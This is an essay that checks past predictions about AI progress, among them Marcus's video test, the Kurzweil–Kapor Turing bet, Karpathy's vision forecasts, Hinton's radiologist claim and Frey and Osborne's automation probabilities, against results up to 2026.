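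Marcus proposed that a program should instead watch any TV show or YouTube video and answer questions about it. One of his example questions was why Walter White, the main character of *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. No character states the answer in a single sentence, so a viewer has to keep track of who the characters are, what they know and what they want. A program would get no marks for changing the subject. Marcus thought existing programs were nowhere near passing such a test. Slashdot's *Replacing the Turing Test* quotes him as ruling out Goostman, Apple's Siri and IBM's Watson, the program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

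Marcus was right about the programs of 2014. Ten years later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about an hour of video and answer questions about it, often well. It is hard to say whether this passes his test, because he set no pass mark and no list of questions. Taken literally, a program that can handle "any" video must never fail, a standard most people could not meet. He and a colleague later proposed a crowdsourced version with open-ended questions about films, podcasts and stories, but it never became a standard test with yearly scores.

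The *Breaking Bad* question also has a flaw that hardly mattered in 2014. A language model can explain Walter White's motives without watching the show, because many web pages discuss the plot. A fair test today would need a new show and a group of ordinary viewers for comparison.

Marcus had not conceded by 2022, when he offered to bet that in 2029 AI would still be unable to watch a film and accurately describe what was happening. That prediction is still open but looks doubtful. The 2014 proposal cannot be scored because it had no deadline.

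### Fortner's flat curve

In *Rest in Peas*, the writer Robert Fortner (2010) used a graph to argue that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. Computers got about 80% of the words right in ordinary conversation in 2001 and had not improved since, while people got up to 98%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked again in 2006 and found no change. By Fortner's account, more data and faster computers had stopped helping, the Pentagon had moved its money elsewhere, and Microsoft no longer aimed for human-level accuracy.

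Fortner explained that the programs chose the statistically more likely words. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely in English than "serve as the installation", so a program given a sound between the two will choose "inspiration". This works most of the time, but the unusual word often carries the meaning, and no collection of text could cover all the sentences people might say. Fortner concluded that computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it reliably. His argument combined trend extrapolation, from a trend that happened to be flat, with an appeal to complexity.

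People in the speech industry objected at once. Speech Technology Magazine's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* argued that Fortner was judging the technology against a science-fiction computer, and compared this to calling aeronautics dead because airliners can't reach the moon. According to a reader's summary on EconLog (2010), Jeff Foley replied that recognition was still improving.

Speech recognition soon began improving again. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used deep neural networks, which have many layers, to cut errors on recorded phone calls by about a third. In October 2016 the company reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of calls, about the same as professional transcribers. Speech in noisy rooms or with strong accents remained harder to recognize, and Brundage's forecast that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017 failed.

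Fortner gave no date, so his timing can't be scored, but his claim that the statistical approach had reached a dead end was proved wrong within about two years. The new programs still relied on statistics, but they used a better method, and then extra data and computing power started to help again. Go programs also plateaued, from 2012 to 2014, shortly before neural networks transformed them.

His graph was also weaker evidence than it looked. US government testers had stopped measuring conversational speech after 2002, so most of the flat part covered years without regular measurements. The 2006 check suggests the stall was real then, but it could hardly show what would happen over the next decade.

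### Hammond's Pulitzer

Kristian Hammond, an enthusiast, did give dates for his predictions. He was a professor at Northwestern University and a founder of Narrative Science, whose software turned tables of data into short news reports. It started with baseball scores and moved on to company earnings. A typical item, published in *Forbes* in 2012, said that analysts expected Wells Fargo to report earnings up 15.7%.

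In September 2011 Hammond told the *New York Times* that a media expert had predicted a program might win a Pulitzer Prize for journalism in 20 years. Hammond disagreed and said it would take five. Built In's *Narrative Science in the NYT* (2011) quotes him as saying "I'll be damned if it's not our technology". No program has won in the fifteen years since, so his forecast was too early, with a timing ratio of at least 3. The 20-year forecast remains open until 2031. By 2016 Hammond was calling the prize a more distant goal, according to Northwestern University's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*, and most of the company's 70 customers were businesses outside the news industry.

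His prediction required more than fluent prose. Language models now write far better than Narrative Science's software did, but prizewinning reporters also find documents, persuade frightened people to talk, and decide which stories are worth a year of work. A jury would also have to be willing to give the award to a program.

In April 2012, Hammond also estimated that computers would write more than 90% of news within 15 years, or by April 2027 (Northwestern University, 2012). Whether he was right will depend on what counts as news. Software can produce a separate report on every children's baseball game and every small company's accounts, and if each of those counts as an article, the machine share could be very large. If "news" means what newspapers and broadcasters publish under their own names, the forecast will almost certainly fail. He did not say which he meant, so the forecast is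 open for now and may turn out to be unscorable.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor dates from 2002, before the period covered here, but Kurzweil repeated his side of it in his 2005 book. He also held to a strict reading in 2014, when he refused to count Eugene Goostman as a pass and expected years of dubious claims before a real one (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

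Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the terms. A committee of three people, one for each side and one neutral, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, on any subject, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the foils may invent life stories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

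- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the foils.

Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 2, for a median of 2. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer has tied with one and beaten another, so it meets the ranking condition even though every judge thought at least one person seemed more human.

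Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, conceded that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or win *Jeopardy!*, because he thought those depended on remembering facts. He expected a long conversation to be harder because he believed that people learn mostly from having bodies, senses and feelings, and that much of what they learn this way never gets written down. A computer that had read every book would therefore lack this knowledge, and a clever judge would notice. Kurzweil based his date of 2029 on hardware. He told Science Friday that he used a chart of how much computing power a fixed sum of money would buy, and assumed that a trillion calculations per second would match a person.

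The closest published experiment is by Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. A judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was human. The machines had instructions to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, gives the detailed results:

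| Program | Length of chat | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot design from the 1960s | 15 minutes | 17% |

Without the role to play, GPT-4.5's success rate was only 36%. Its success therefore depended largely on not sounding like a helpful assistant. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar outcome in a smaller experiment in Finnish. In 36 games, judges identified the machine correctly 17 times, got it wrong 16 times and couldn't decide 3 times. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

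These results do not settle the bet. If a program fooled each of Kurzweil's three judges independently with a probability of 0.59, it would fool at least two of them with a probability of 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 + 0.59³, or about 0.63. But the bet's two-hour interviews are eight times as long as the longest of those chats, and the committee can choose judges who know how to catch a machine. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's judges asked anything that tested knowledge or reasoning, and most relied on style and the feel of the conversation. Kapor imagined a judge who would question the machine for hours about what it is like to have a body.

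The rules also help Kurzweil by letting him call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it, and he wins the bet if a machine passes at any session. They require at least three rounds of interviews in each session but include no method for combining the results, which could cause a dispute if the results differ.

As of December 2026 the bet is open. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) posted a question about it, users give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The site's median forecast for when a program will pass a similar test, with long conversations and judges who know what to look for, is May 2029, just inside the deadline. The two forecasts are consistent only if people expect the bet's committee to be fairly lenient. Kapor's reasoning now looks weaker. Programs that learned mostly from text can talk about hunger, embarrassment or a stubbed toe well enough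 to get through 15 minutes of conversation, so more of this knowledge had been written down than he supposed.

### Whether a pass shows understanding

Many critics respond to these results by arguing that a machine can pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. The Winograd schemas provide good evidence for this. Of the 273 standard sentences, 37 had giveaways that their authors had missed. In one, a tree falls through a roof during a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose "roof" from word statistics alone. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others, in which the programs' scores dropped significantly when they made the scoring stricter and removed such clues. Programs that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the right explanation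 for that choice.

Some judges in Turing's test took ELIZA for a person because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen themselves question how well the test measures intelligence.

However, the critics had picked these tests because they thought only a machine with common sense could pass them. If they can withdraw any test once a machine passes it, no result could count against them. Their reply is more useful when it comes with a prediction, for instance that a machine relying on tricks will do badly when the questions change. The pronoun programs of 2019 did do badly when the questions changed. Kocijan and colleagues admit, though, that Elazar's experiments covered only systems trained specially for the task, not the more general language models that came later.

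Their paper also suggests harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day, though they make mistakes, some of them silly. Hofstadter was right that engineers would beat the schemas without first working out a theory of understanding. He was wrong to expect a narrow solution to one kind of puzzle, because the same kind of model went on to translate, write essays and program. The critics' reply, which was strong against the programs of 2019, is therefore much weaker against those of 2026.

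The organisers of the Winograd challenge considered making programs explain their answers, which might have delayed a pass and made it more convincing. They decided against it because nobody knew how to grade explanations consistently.

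## Vision: researchers' own estimates and public promises

From 2011 to 2016, people who built vision programs did not forecast their progress especially well, although knowing what the programs could do and what other laboratories were trying should have given them an advantage over outside critics. Two estimates from inside the field were far too cautious, and the dates promised after the breakthrough of 2012 tended to be too early.

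### A ceiling for CIFAR-10

In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student in computer science, sorted tiny photographs by hand from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten categories, such as birds, dogs and trucks. Researchers train programs on 50,000 of the images and test them on the other 10,000. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Karpathy reported getting about 94% of 400 images right, against about 80% for the best program. He thought it would be hard to get programs above 80%, but guessed that improvements might reach 85–90%.

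Programs passed 90% by early 2013. In 2015 Karpathy added a note to the post calling the prediction "way off", because the best programs had reached 95%, slightly above his own score. He had set no deadline, so the estimate amounts to a weak prediction of "never", and its verdict is "too late".

Karpathy's reasons were sensible for the software of 2011. The best program sorted small patches of the training pictures into 4,000 typical kinds, then described each new picture by the kinds its own patches resembled. Increasing the number of kinds from 1,600 to 4,000 had raised its score only from 77% to 80%. Karpathy also thought 50,000 training pictures were too few. The birds, for example, varied in species, size and pose, and sometimes only part of the body showed. Many test pictures had no close match in the training set.

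That is a serious problem for a program that compares patches. The neural networks that replaced it learned their own visual features over several layers, and programmers enlarged the training set by adding flipped and shifted copies of each picture. Karpathy had identified the weak point in his estimate, writing that the upper limit depended on "how wrong I am about the lack of training data".

### The president's foot on the scale

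Eighteen months later, Karpathy made a much broader claim. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) used a single photograph to argue that computers were "very, very far" from understanding what they see. According to *Revisiting Karpathy's “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024), the photograph was taken in a locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010. It shows President Obama putting a toe on the back of a scale while Marvin Nicholson, who organised his trips, weighs himself.

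According to Karpathy, a viewer who laughs has worked out all of the following in about half a second:

- Some of the people in the picture are only reflections in mirrors.
- One of the men is Obama, though his face takes up only a few pixels.
- Another man is standing on a scale. The scale is barely visible, so his posture has to give it away.
- Obama's foot is on the scale, which is a fact about three-dimensional space and not about the flat image.
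- Pressing on a scale makes the reading too high.
- The man being weighed can't see the foot and probably can't feel it.
- People are sensitive about their weight, so the reading is about to confuse him.
- The people behind him can see this coming and find it funny.
- Presidents don't usually do this sort of thing, which makes it funnier.

(Karpathy took the locker room for a hallway, but he still got the joke.)

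He asked how anyone could even collect the data to teach a computer things like how a scale works. Existing programs each did one small job and, in his words, "only half" worked. He had heard the argument that much more data and a few improvements in training would be enough, but he didn't believe it. He suspected that a computer would need a body and years of experience in the world.

### The contest that autumn

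Karpathy published his post on 22 October 2012. Less than two weeks earlier, researchers had met in Florence to discuss the neural network that had won that year's ImageNet contest.

The network's design was old. Its first layer detects edges between light and dark, the second detects combinations of edges, and so on until the last layer can identify what is in the picture, such as a dog. *Helping robots see the big picture* quotes Yann LeCun, who built early versions, on why this approach had made little progress in the 1980s: "We just did not have the computers that we needed." Researchers also had too few pictures. The main contest of 2005 to 2010 used about 15,000 photographs in 20 categories, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Object Recognition* (2025). Fei-Fei Li's team then built ImageNet, a far larger collection, by paying tens of thousands of people online to sort the pictures. In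 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, and two students used two graphics chips to train a network on 1.2 million of these pictures.

Each contest entry gets five guesses at the main object in a picture, and an error means that all five are wrong. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) gives the winning error rates below. The last column shows what the error rate would have been if it had kept falling by 41% a year, as it did from 2011 to 2012.

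| Year | Winning error rate | Extrapolated from 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | |
| 2012 | 15.3% | |
| 2013 | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Extrapolating from two data points at a constant rate of decline would have given a good forecast in October 2012. The extrapolated curve crosses the usual figure for human error, 5.1%, in late 2014, and Microsoft researchers got below that figure in February 2015. Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in 2012, because Karpathy didn't produce the human figure until 2014, when he labelled 1,500 of the pictures himself. The figure is also only one trained person's score. A second volunteer, who had practised less, got about 12% wrong.

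The 2016 review also predicted that the true error would "soon" fall below 2%. Programs had reported error rates below 2% in 2019, but "soon" is too vague to score.

Karpathy's post mentions ImageNet, but only as an example of how narrow the field's tests were, since labelling a picture is a long way from understanding a joke. He was right about the test, but he missed that the winning method was general and improved with more data and computing power. This was easy to miss in 2012, because neural networks had been out of favour since the mid-1990s and had just had their first big win. His list of inferences probably misled him too. It describes everything a person does when looking at the picture, and it is natural to assume that someone would have to program each item separately.

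### What later models made of the photograph

In July 2021, Ishan Misra, a vision researcher at Facebook, still thought the problem was distant. When Lex Fridman asked him about the Obama picture on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Misra said that a program could learn to guess whether a picture was funny, but that real understanding of this kind was "really out there". He also said that people are poor at predicting how far a technique will go, and that his own predictions might look "completely stupid" in ten years.

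It took less than two. In April 2022 DeepMind (2022) announced Flamingo, a program that could hold a conversation about a picture. In a lecture at Yale, Azerbayev (2023) presented it as a step towards Karpathy's challenge and explained how it worked. DeepMind took a language model and a vision model that it had already trained, left both unchanged, and trained only the connections between them. Much of the training data consisted of 1.8 billion captioned pictures and videos. One of the lecture's discussion questions was whether joining two models this way was "a hack, or a deep insight".

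Joining a vision model to a language model at least resolved Karpathy's question about data. Nobody had to collect examples of how scales work, because the language model had already learned about scales, body weight and presidents from what people had written.

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* described a model that accepts pictures as well as text. In one example, the model explains why a picture of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging socket is funny. Karpathy, who had just rejoined OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that GPT-4 had also solved the Obama picture, but he worried that his own earlier post explaining the joke might have been in its training data.

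New pictures are better evidence because no one could have written about them before. DeepMind's demonstration of Flamingo included a conversation about a "soup monster" that another program had just drawn. In *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), Yang, Li and colleagues at Microsoft tried GPT-4's vision on a wide range of tasks. They chose examples to show what the model could do, so their report can't be used to estimate how often the model fails.

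Models still fail on some jokes. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) collects picture jokes in Bangla, including one that uses a photograph of Obama putting a medal on himself. GPT-5.2 correctly interpreted this as a joke about self-praise, but Grok-4.1 interpreted it as encouragement to work hard and earn a medal. The jokes in the collection depend on Bengali culture and on the words as well as the picture. This makes them harder for most models than the picture of a man on a scale, and many people outside Bangladesh and India would miss them too.

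"Very, very far" can't be scored because it has no date. The gap was about ten years and five months, which can fairly be called long. His suspicion that computers would need bodies was wrong for this picture, and Kapor's similar argument about conversation now looks weak too. His emphasis on three-dimensional space has held up better. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2025) found that general models were much better at questions of meaning, such as what an object is, than at geometry, such as how far away it is, so a model can explain why the toe on the scale is funny but still be poor at judging where the toe is.

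### Five years to recognise a bird

In *Tasks*, an xkcd web comic published on 24 September 2014, someone asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photograph was taken in a national park and whether it shows a bird. The programmer asks for a few hours to do the park check, and a research team and five years to do the bird check.

Less than a month later, engineers at the photo site Flickr released a web page that did both. As a forecast, the comic was too late, with a timing ratio of about 0.01. That score is slightly unfair, since the comic is a joke and the research was already under way. Flickr's engineers had been working on image recognition for more than a year, and explain xkcd's *1425* points out that many research groups had by then put in the years the programmer asked for. Her estimate would have been quite good in 2009, but the field changed so quickly that it was out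 of date by 2014.

The comic's hover text describes a much worse forecast from the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asked some undergraduates to get a computer to identify the objects in a scene and expected them to finish by the end of the summer. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, notes that the bird check has gone from PhD-level work to trivially easy, but thinks the comic's main point still stands. People outside computing often can't tell which requests are easy and which are almost impossible, and in 2014 the programmer couldn't tell either.

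### Better than human senses

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2015 that one of the company's goals for the next five to ten years was to do better than people at the main human senses, which he listed as vision, hearing, language and "general cognition". In April 2016 he gave investors the same range of years but listed only seeing, hearing and language, and added that this would not make computers better than people at thinking in general. Both ten-year periods had ended by the end of April 2026.

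He named no tests, so whether he was right depends on which ones we choose. On the standard tests of the time, his prediction was right for two narrow skills, with years to spare. Programs had already beaten the human score on ImageNet when he spoke to investors, and within months Microsoft's software matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls.

Ramachandran and colleagues tested general models on standard vision tasks beyond labelling, such as outlining objects and estimating depth, and found them well behind specialist programs on every task. But they compared the models with other software, not with people, and Zuckerberg hadn't promised that one system would do everything. His goal for vision as a whole can't be scored. The 2015 version of his goal set too early a date, since no system was better than people at general cognition by the end of 2025.

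### The story of a video

Hinton named a clearer task in November 2014, when he answered questions on Reddit. He said he would be disappointed if, in five years, nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. "Disappointed" suggests that he thought such a system was more likely than not.

By November 2019 programs could describe a short clip in a sentence, such as "a man is playing a guitar", but that is hardly a story. Flamingo could answer questions about videos in 2022, but most of the clips it learned from lasted less than 20 seconds. In February 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro following the plot of a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. Because the film is silent, the program could not rely on a transcript of the speech. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten observed about Marcus's similar test that a program with such a transcript may not need to watch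 most videos at all.

Measured from Hinton's remark, the timing ratio is about 1.9 if the ability arrived with the Keaton demonstration, or 1.5 if a more generous scorer accepts Flamingo. His date was too early either way, but the ability did arrive within a decade. Ordinary viewers can now use it through a YouTube button that lets them ask Gemini about a video.

Current systems can also connect images with sound. *Audio-Visual Flamingo* (2026) gives an example from a news programme about Joe Biden's farewell address. The model's account describes a theme of defeat, citing the family's black clothes, a host's remark about them, a ghostly image of Biden, and a caption reporting that 61% of Americans considered his presidency a failure. It gives times for most of these.

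### Radiologists

Hinton's best-known prediction was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In the autumn of 2016, he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. He was predicting both that software would read images more accurately and that hospitals would stop needing new radiologists.

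The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from breast screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program rated the risk in each mammogram and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

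Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, since some would never have caused harm. The trial also counted the cancers found between screenings, which are often ones the readers had missed. In January 2026 *The Lancet* published the figures, 1.55 per thousand with AI and 1.76 without. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that readers in the AI group missed more of the dangerous cancers than readers in the other group did.

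MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, but Hinton had predicted that the software itself would be better than radiologists. A smaller Swedish study, published in 2023, came closer to testing that prediction. Among about 55,000 women, a program working alone would have found 246 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The program had therefore roughly matched two specialists seven years after Hinton spoke, and one radiologist is easier to beat than two. For mammograms, his five-year forecast was too optimistic, but he was right about ten years.

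His prediction was too early for scans in general. Radiologists read images of every part of the body and have to recognise thousands of conditions, some very rare. In September 2025, qualified radiologists scored 83% on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases, while trainees scored 45% and GPT-5 scored 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further, but a test of difficult cases is still weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

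The claim about jobs has failed more clearly. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Britain was short of nearly a third of the radiologists it needed in 2024. Reading images is only part of the job, which also includes performing procedures and advising other doctors. Economists making estimates for whole occupations faced the same difficulty. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

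Following his advice would have caused a shortage of radiologists, although he may yet prove right about the direction of change. American radiologists need about five years of specialist training after medical school, so if hospitals had taken no trainees from 2017, none would have qualified from 2022 onwards. About 1,100 qualify each year, so the country would now have more than 5,000 fewer radiologists, a loss of about one in seven.

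## Coding and office work: economists' estimates of what could be automated

Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs failed partly because reading scans is only one of the things a radiologist does. In task analysis, economists who study automation split a job into steps, decide which steps machines can't do, and infer which jobs are safe. A bookkeeper, for example, adds up columns, matches payments to invoices and phones customers who haven't paid. In 2005 software could do the adding and matching but not the phoning, so bookkeeping looked vulnerable and debt negotiation looked safe. The results depend on the judgement about what machines can't do, which the leading economists in this field based in 2005 on whether a programmer could write down the rules.

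### Tasks without rules

Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, argued that computers replace people at tasks that follow known routines. Mortgage underwriters once made a good living deciding on loan applications, but by 2004 computers did nearly all of that work. Levy and Murnane expected people to keep "expert thinking" (solving problems that have no routine solution) and "complex communication" (persuading, explaining and interpreting). MIT News brought the argument to a general audience in 2005 with *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*.

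Levy and Murnane's example of a task beyond computers was driving. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody would ever write down all the rules, but engineers made progress by having programs learn from recordings of traffic.

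An earlier paper of theirs, written with the economist David Autor in 2003, called a task "routine" if a programmer could spell out explicit rules for it. It gave reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of a task that failed this test. By then Yann LeCun's neural networks, which had learned to read handwriting from examples, had been reading millions of cheques a day for American banks for about five years.

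In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor argued that the hardest tasks to automate would be those people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a face or writing a persuasive paragraph, because a programmer has to spell out the steps. The paradox is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Autor considered two ways around the problem. Engineers could simplify a machine's surroundings until it needed little judgement, as they do in factories, or a program could infer the unstated rules from examples. He thought learning from examples gave uneven results, and doubted that a program could reliably recognise chairs from pictures without understanding that they are for sitting on.

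Autor identified the method that would get around his paradox, but he underrated it. Nobody can fully explain how to write a persuasive paragraph, yet language models learned to do it from paragraphs people had written. Autor set no date, so his claim can't be scored. The claim holds up better for skills that leave few records, such as buttoning a shirt. People have put an enormous amount of text online, but almost no information about what their fingers feel when they fasten a button.

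### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, had already dropped the requirement for explicit rules. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both worked at Oxford. They argued that with enough data engineers could automate almost any task, unless it ran into one of three "bottlenecks":

- Perception and manipulation, such as picking out objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular things, and recovering after dropping one.
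- Creative intelligence, meaning the ability to come up with ideas that are both new and valuable. They thought novelty was easy for a program, and that the obstacle was telling it what people value.
- Social intelligence, as in negotiation, persuasion and care.

They thought occupations that depended heavily on these abilities were unlikely to go to machines within a decade or two.

To turn this into numbers, they first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, accountants and taxi drivers, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, clergy and waiters.

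Next they took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor. Three cover physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two cover creativity (originality and fine arts), and four cover dealing with other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

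Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels, on the 70 occupations. It computes a score f from an occupation's nine ratings and converts the score into a probability, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50%, 2.75 gives 94%, and −3.1 gives about 4%. Occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data.

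They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation with each label, it ranked the "automatable" one higher 89% of the time. That is good performance, but it only shows that the labels followed a pattern. The classifier would also have learned any mistakes the labellers made about what machines could do.

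For six of the 70 labelled occupations, the classifier's probability fell on the opposite side of 50% from the label. Four occupations labelled safe came out above 50%: waiters (94%), hunters and trappers (77%), hotel maids and other housekeeping cleaners (69%), and transport managers (59%). Surveyors and judges' law clerks, labelled automatable, came out at 38% and 41%. Frey and Osborne saw this as a way to correct mistaken labels, but for waiters, at least, the original label looks more accurate than the classifier's estimate.

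### Waiters before programmers

These are some of the probabilities in the paper's own table:

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Chefs and head cooks | 10% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Fast-food cooks | 81% |
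| Technical writers | 89% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 94% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |

Frey and Osborne wrote that readers could treat their probabilities as a rough timeline, with the most probable occupations automated first. The probability for a single occupation is hard to score before the deadline, but the order can be checked now. It was badly wrong for software, writing and mathematics. By December 2026, AI does a large part of what developers and writers do and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while people still do nearly all the serving in restaurants.

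The paper's averages show the mistake. Occupations in the high-risk group had a mean originality rating of 32, against 51 in the low-risk group, so the classifier treated originality as strong protection. For manual dexterity, the means were 36 in the high-risk group and 22 in the low-risk group. Dexterity therefore gave a job no visible protection, although the paper's text said that manipulation was unlikely to be fully solved in the next decade or two, which proved a better forecast than the table. The most likely cause is the labels assigned by hand. The people who assigned them had marked dishwashers, fast-food cooks and sewing-machine operators as automatable with 2013 equipment, and waiters must have had fairly similar ratings on the nine scales.

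Two later studies measured what people use AI for. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published *Working with AI*, which matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to the tasks of each occupation. In March 2026 Anthropic combined estimates of what language models can do with records of how people use its Claude models at work. The table compares both with the 2013 probabilities.

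| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Measured exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Among the highest (Microsoft) |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Highest (Microsoft) |
| Computer programmers | 48% | Highest (Anthropic) |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Among the highest (both) |
| Data entry keyers | 99% | Among the highest (Anthropic) |
| Telemarketers | 99% | Among the highest (Microsoft) |
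| Dishwashers | 77% | Among the lowest (both) |
| Roofers | 90% | Among the lowest (Microsoft) |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Among the lowest (Anthropic) |

The 2013 ranking did well on clerical and telephone work and badly on creative and manual work. The comparison is a little unfair for manual work, because both studies looked at language models and would have missed tasks that robots could do, such as washing dishes. The studies are still good evidence about office work, where the 2013 paper seems to have been wrong to treat creativity as a barrier to automation.

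Frey and Osborne's prediction about social intelligence has not held up much better. They wrote that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, but not persuasion. Language models now routinely draft legal documents, and they can also persuade people. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. A short debate by text is much easier than a year of negotiations with a supplier, but persuasion was the paper's own example of a task that needs social intelligence.

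### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

The paper's most famous figure is 47%, the share of American employment, or about 65 million people, in occupations to which Frey and Osborne gave a probability of automation above 70%. They were estimating what machines could do, and expressly declined to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, since that also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. Newspapers often misreported the figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear.

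The deadline is also vague, since the jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033. Slides by Osborne give the date as 2030. The 47% is therefore still unresolved as a forecast of what could be automated. It wasn't a forecast of job losses, so it can't be scored as one.

In a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a survey of what workers actually did, about three-quarters of these clerks worked in teams or dealt with people face to face. Using individual workers' tasks instead of job titles, Arntz,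 Gregory and Zierahn estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The gap between the two estimates comes almost entirely from how each study divided up the work, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

Counting tasks can also make a job look safer than it is. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their reappraisal ten years later. No robot ever learned to carry a ladder down the street and light a gas lamp, so the job would have looked safe in a task analysis. Electric lamps removed the need for the ladder, and then engineers switched on whole streets from a substation. Amazon similarly avoided the difficult problem of how warehouse robots could work out where they were by putting bar-code stickers on the floor.

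Even when jobs have disappeared, it is hard to tell why. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2018), which grew out of a paper for a conference in March 2005, describes a General Electric repairman who had to phone a customer for directions in 2003 because the work order lacked the street address. Speech-recognition software had taken the customer's call, but the repairman blamed a call centre that had just moved from India to Costa Rica. The paper argues that computers and foreign workers replace people in similar occupations and reinforce each other. Programming may be an example. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 363,000 computer programmers in 2010 and about 186,000 in 2020, before language models could write much useful code. Work moving abroad and employers changing job titles probably explain much of the fall.

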